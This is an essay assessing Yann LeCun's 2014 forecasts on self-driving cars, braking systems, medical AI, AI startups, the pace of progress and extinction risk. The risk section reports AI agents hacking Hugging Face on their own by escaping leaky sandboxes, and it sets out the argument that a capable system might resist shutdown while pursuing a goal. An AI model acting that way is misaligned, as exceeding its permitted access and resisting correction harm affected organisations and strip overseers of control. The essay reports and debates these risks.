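In 2014 LeCun named self-driving cars among machine learning's biggest applications of the coming decade. Engineers grade such cars by how much they can do alone. A Level 2 car steers and brakes but needs a driver to watch the road constantly. A Level 4 car drives without human supervision under certain conditions, such as within one city, and a Level 5 car would do so anywhere. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its Level 4 cars to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary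 from IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute.

By LeCun's deadline, driverless cars worked but were still rare. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo's own researchers, covered 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, which is only about three crashes. IIHS reports that between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, while people drove about 222 billion in the same places. That is roughly one driverless mile for every 4,400 human ones.

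The service has since grown quickly. It was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, although Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles.

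Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The figures below run to June 2026 and include every crash with a reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
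| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Harvey (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries.

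The percentages depend heavily on the human estimates, because the human rate more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco while Waymo's varies little between cities. Waymo adjusts the human figures towards the streets its cars use most, and raises the injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

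IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, they had 4% more.

None of the human estimates on Waymo's page covers freeways, where the company has had more trouble. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company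 then paused its freeway rides nationwide, as it had from May until late July. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's past record may not describe the cars now on the road, because the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. He also said that remote staff still help when a car has difficulty.

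LeCun's forecast about cars was partly right. Driverless taxis existed by May 2024, but they were not yet one of machine learning's biggest applications. In July 2026, according to French Tech Journal, he said that there were still no Level 5 cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere. IIHS agrees, but his 2014 answer did not specify that ability, so Level 5 is too strict a test of his forecast.

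### The 40 per cent claim about automatic braking

LeCun also said on Reddit that AI would reduce traffic accidents. He told Manyika that it already had, saying that automatic emergency braking systems, "all using convolutional neural networks", had become mandatory in Europe and cut frontal collisions by 40%. The published conversation cites *Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking in Real-World Rear-End Crashes* (Fildes, Keall and colleagues, 2015), which pooled police records from six countries.

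They compared how often cars ran into the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind, which braking systems should not affect much. The effectiveness *E* is

*E* = 1 − (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of equipped cars that struck another vehicle and that were struck from behind, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for similar cars without the system. In one country the figures were 21 and 84 for equipped cars and 202 and 435 for the others. This gives 1 − 0.25/0.464, or 46%. The result for all six countries was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 53%.

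LeCun's number is therefore close, but the study does not support the rest of his claim. It measured rear-end crashes rather than all frontal collisions, and compared cars with and without automatic braking rather than measuring the effect of a European law. The equipped cars were mostly Volvos, some of them 2008 models, with low-speed systems that relied on radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These cars predate the widespread use of convolutional networks, LeCun's invention, in computer vision, so the study is evidence for automatic braking but not for those networks. It may also overstate the benefit if cars that brake sharply are more likely to be hit from behind, since this would raise *b* and make the system look more effective.

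### Robots and medical decisions

"Maintenance robots and such" were the least successful of the applications LeCun listed. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *World Robotics 2025* that almost 200,000 service robots were sold for professional use in 2024, but more than half of them moved goods. Robots that inspect industrial sites or clean floors were also on sale, but they usually did one fixed job. A robot that could find and repair a fault in an unfamiliar building was still a research goal in May 2024, so this forecast did not come true.

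LeCun agrees that little has changed since then. In July 2026 he said that there were still no domestic robots and that machines could not do what a 10-year-old can. According to French Tech Journal, he blamed the same weakness for the absence of Level 5 cars, saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" with data from video and industrial sensors. This is an overstatement, since many current models can describe a photograph or a video clip. But acting on what a camera shows is harder than describing it, and even V-JEPA 2 has handled only short, simple tasks with robot arms.

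There has been more progress in medicine. LeCun said AI would "help our doctors make medical decisions", but gave no date. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 882 authorised medical devices that used AI, most of them for reading scans. Authorisation does not show that patients benefit, but a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening gives better evidence.

Normally two radiologists examine each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported early results for about 80,000 women in a trial of screening with AI. For half of the women, an AI system first rated each scan's risk of cancer and marked suspicious places for the radiologists to see. Only the riskiest of these scans went to two radiologists, while one examined the rest. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per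 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening had missed. Among almost 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse, and it did. On this evidence, LeCun's forecast about doctors was correct.

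Chatbots have had less clear effects on doctors' judgement. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so it could have given useful advice, but the doctors who could consult it gained little.

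## Hype, the pace of progress and the risk from advanced AI

Reddit users also asked LeCun about companies that hoped to build general intelligence by copying the brain. According to FastML, he called Vicarious, a Californian start-up, "mostly hype". He said that Numenta, founded by the inventor Jeff Hawkins, had received more publicity than it deserved, thanks to Hawkins's fame in Silicon Valley.

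### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA claim

LeCun had first attacked Vicarious seven months earlier. In October 2013 the company announced that its software could solve up to 90% of modern CAPTCHAs, the images of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. A CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program can solve 1% of them (Vicarious, 2013). But the company released a video rather than a paper. Dileep George, one of its founders, said publishing was "very constraining" because it made researchers think only a year ahead, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. His co-founder Scott Phoenix did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

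LeCun called the announcement "AI hype of the worst kind" in a post that someone copied into *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'*, a thread on Numenta's mailing list. He argued that it is easy to succeed on a dataset you built yourself, because nobody else has tried to beat you. He also feared a backlash, saying hype had already killed AI about four times in five decades. George replied that Vicarious had tested its software on 10,000 CAPTCHAs that anyone could download from Google's service, and he promised results on standard benchmarks.

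By the time of the Reddit session, LeCun had better evidence. He said Vicarious's only demonstration was far behind what an ordinary convolutional network could do, and linked to a Google blog post and a conference paper. The paper was almost certainly *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery*, in which Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of Google's CAPTCHAs. LeCun was also criticising an investment by his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, whom SiliconANGLE (2017) lists among Vicarious's backers.

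Vicarious eventually published its method. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, Lehrach, Kansky and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that represents an object's outline separately from its surface and its background. The designers built in this structure, so the system did not have to learn it from examples. It read text in photographs better than deep networks did, with one three-hundredth of the training data. A single model solved 66.6% of Google's CAPTCHAs and 57 to 64% of three other kinds, according to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), and versions tuned to one style solved up to 90%. Unlike convolutional networks trained on CAPTCHAs, the system did not do badly when the letters were slightly further apart.

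The CAPTCHA result was therefore real, but it did not lead to the general vision system George had promised. In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Vicarious for an undisclosed price. Vicarious had raised about $250 million by then, according to The American Bazaar. Phoenix and a team of engineers moved to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. "Mostly hype" was a fair description, because Vicarious had set out to build full AI and ended up making software for industrial robots.

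### Numenta and the benchmark test

Numenta's method, hierarchical temporal memory, imitates the circuits of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Hawkins believes these circuits learn sequences and predict what will come next. LeCun thought Hawkins had the right intuition and agreed that future AI would be hierarchical. But he said Hawkins had greatly underestimated how hard it was to make such ideas work, and that the method had not come close to the best results on any serious task.

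In the mailing list thread, Hawkins told colleagues to promise little, because in 20 or 50 years people would see that there had only been one way to build intelligent machines. In 2015 Numenta published its own benchmark for spotting unusual events in streams of data, and its software ranked first on it. LeCun had told people to distrust this sort of success. The company later used ideas from its brain research to make conventional deep networks run faster, and in 2024 it started an open-source project based on a newer version of Hawkins's theory. Hierarchical temporal memory has not become a leading method for vision or language, so LeCun's judgement has held up, although Hawkins's 20 years will not be over until 2033.

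LeCun's test for claims of general intelligence was the error rate on MNIST or ImageNet. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of digits, including 10,000 for testing, and ImageNet is the image collection used in a yearly contest. Both are public, so a company cannot pick easy examples, and anyone can compare its score with others. LeCun was also strict about descriptions of his own field, and said in an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* that the one he liked least was that deep learning "works just like the brain".

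*Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry*, a blog post about a talk LeCun gave at MIT in November 2015, objects that convolutional networks failed to beat any existing benchmark during the two decades he had worked on them, and that by his own test people would have been right to dismiss them. LeCun had in effect answered this on Reddit 18 months earlier, when he said that convolutional networks "were always the record holder on MNIST".

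"Always" is a slight exaggeration. LeCun's own table of MNIST results includes a support vector machine that made 56 errors on the 10,000 test digits in 2002, when the best convolutional network listed had made about 70. A convolutional network retook the lead the next year with about 40 errors. Convolutional networks were still always close to the top, unlike Numenta's method.

The objection is stronger for photographs. LeCun admitted on Reddit that, before ImageNet, convolutional networks had done only fairly well on most standard collections of photographs, which he blamed on the small number of training examples. Anyone who had applied his test to those collections in 2008 could have dismissed the method that won the ImageNet contest four years later. The test works well on companies that say they have already succeeded, but it can wrongly reject an idea that needs more data or faster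 computers.

### Big data and data science

LeCun disliked the phrase "Big Data" and preferred "data science", by which he meant extracting knowledge from data automatically or semi-automatically. He said on Reddit that data science was here to stay because data was growing exponentially and human brain power was not, so machines would have to extract most of the world's knowledge.

In a separate interview in February 2014, he told Piatetsky that today's big data would be tomorrow's "little data". He had seen people insist on using Hadoop, a system for spreading work across many computers, for datasets that would fit on a flash drive. He also predicted that many top universities would have data science departments within ten years. He had an interest in the subject's growth as the founder of NYU's data science centre, but he was right. Yale renamed its statistics department "Statistics and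 Data Science" in 2017, the University of Virginia opened a School of Data Science in 2019, and in 2023 Berkeley created a college that includes the subject.

### Whether AI has arrived gradually

On Reddit, LeCun said that AI would arrive progressively rather than "one day out of the blue," leaving time to think about how to deal with it. He had been more cautious about deep learning itself in the February interview with Piatetsky. He said that a new set of techniques makes researchers feel as if they are driving down a highway, when they are really in thick fog and the highway is a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said that deep learning might go through hype followed by a backlash, as each earlier method had, but this has not happened in the more than 12 years since.

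He also warned that progress which looks exponential may really follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Suppose one quantity doubles every year without limit, and another starts out the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Years | No limit | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

For the first five years, hardly anyone could tell exponential growth from growth that eventually levels off. This is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, but it doesn't show where the limit is.

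LeCun's expectation of gradual progress was fairly conventional, as other researchers also thought advanced AI would take decades. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from 170 people were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents typically gave machines only a 10% chance of greatly surpassing people within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

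Recent progress has been much faster than this suggests. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

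A pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve. At a 2.5% pass rate, average quality is about 1.96 standard deviations below the mark, and at 41.3% it is about 0.22 below. If average quality rose at a constant speed over the 13 months, the pass rate would have gone from 2.5% to 14% in the first half of the period and from 14% to 41% in the second. The improvement in quality may therefore have been smooth, but it was still very large for that period.

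Google DeepMind's experience supports LeCun more directly. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a former student of LeCun's who worked with him on the pedestrian experiment, said in an interview published at the end of November that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February 2026 than before.

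LeCun was right that AI would arrive through many visible steps, but it is less clear that those steps have left enough time to think. The European Union took about three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, while AI took about one year to go from failing nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index to passing two in five.

### Human-level AI and the limits of language models

LeCun has long held that machines will one day match human intelligence, but his estimate of when has moved earlier. In April 2017 he said it would take decades (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). By October 2024 he thought world models could get there in "a decade or so" (*Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’*, 2024). Taken literally, these statements move the date from 2037 or later to about 2034. In the more recent conversation published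 by LeCun and Manyika, he said only that it would happen "at some point", after a few conceptual breakthroughs. He dismissed the idea that ten people working in secret could manage it within a few years.

LeCun has been more consistent in denying that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence. Browning and LeCun argued in *AI and the limits of language* in 2022 that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe", a line Marcus quotes in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who shares many of these doubts, complains in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun's views on language models have changed. LeCun called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. In 2024 he said that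 they were not as smart as a house cat, according to TechSpot.

His favourite argument compares a language model with a small child. He gave the figures again in an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, while the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

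16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic doesn't support this, because the two totals are nearly equal. Bytes also don't measure how much there is to learn. Two moments of looking at the same wall produce nearly the same data, whereas a page of a physics textbook summarizes centuries of observation. Children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason without any of those 115 terabytes. His case is stronger on what text leaves out, such as how a cup feels as it starts to slip, and the slow progress of robots supports this part.

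LeCun's claim is also narrower than it sounds. The leading companies no longer train their models on text alone but add images and reinforcement learning, so these models could reach human level without proving him wrong. He has also conceded some exceptions. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions, and he made them a month before Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2014 he told people to judge grand claims by test scores. Language models now have excellent scores, so he has to argue that the tests don't measure what matters.

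### The risk to humanity

Someone on Reddit asked LeCun about Eliezer Yudkowsky's efforts to make advanced AI "friendly", or safe for humanity. He replied that researchers were "still very, very far" from building machines intelligent enough to threaten human existence, so there was time to think. But he called it a problem "we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

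LeCun still held the first half of that answer in 2017, when he told Castellanos that superhuman AI was certainly far away. He had largely abandoned the second half by 2023, when he called fears of extinction "preposterous". He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to social species with hierarchies. He said orangutans are clever but do not want to dominate anyone. He compared AI safety to making jet airliners reliable, and proposed giving AI systems objectives they could not violate. TIME's editors added that thousands of people had died during the trial and error that made air travel safe.

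Many safety researchers would answer that a machine doesn't need a desire to dominate to be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and harder to achieve after someone has switched the machine off. A capable system could therefore resist control while pursuing an ordinary task. The built-in objectives LeCun proposes are meant to prevent this, but they would have to cover situations the designers had not foreseen.

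By March 2024 LeCun was more worried about a few companies controlling AI, which he called a much bigger danger "than everything else" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. In October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He was also not concerned that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own that July. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. He may be right, but that is not very reassuring, because safety researchers worry about just such cases, where a system pursues the goal it was given by means nobody intended and its developers fail to contain it.

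LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners disagree with him. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. He has argued for several years that nobody knows how to guarantee that a machine more capable than people will behave as they intend, or when such a machine will arrive, so preparations should start early. The Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so LeCun's point that today's AI is not clever enough to take over does not rebut his estimate.

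Timing no longer explains much of the disagreement. LeCun's 2024 estimate of "a decade or so" for human-level AI covers roughly the same period as Hubinger's. They disagree about whether people will be able to control such machines, which no experiment has settled. These worries extended beyond a fringe in 2014. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave, on average, an 18% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, although the most-cited AI researchers among them gave 8%.

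LeCun's 2014 statement about risk is too vague to score. "Very, very far" could mean 15 years or 100, and he did not say what a machine would have to do to count as a threat. Both he and his critics would have expected humanity to survive until 2026, so its survival doesn't show who was right. If a dangerous machine appeared in 2035, he could still say that 21 years was a long time in computing.

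His forecast that AI would be no more and no less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car, air travel, television, the computer or the internet is similarly hard to judge, because those inventions differed enormously in their effects. Vaccines prevented hundreds of millions of deaths, while television mainly changed how people spent their leisure time. Either effect could fit the forecast, and LeCun did not say whether to measure disruption in lives, jobs or income. The forecast would clearly be wrong if AI replaced most human work or caused a catastrophe, but AI has done neither so far.
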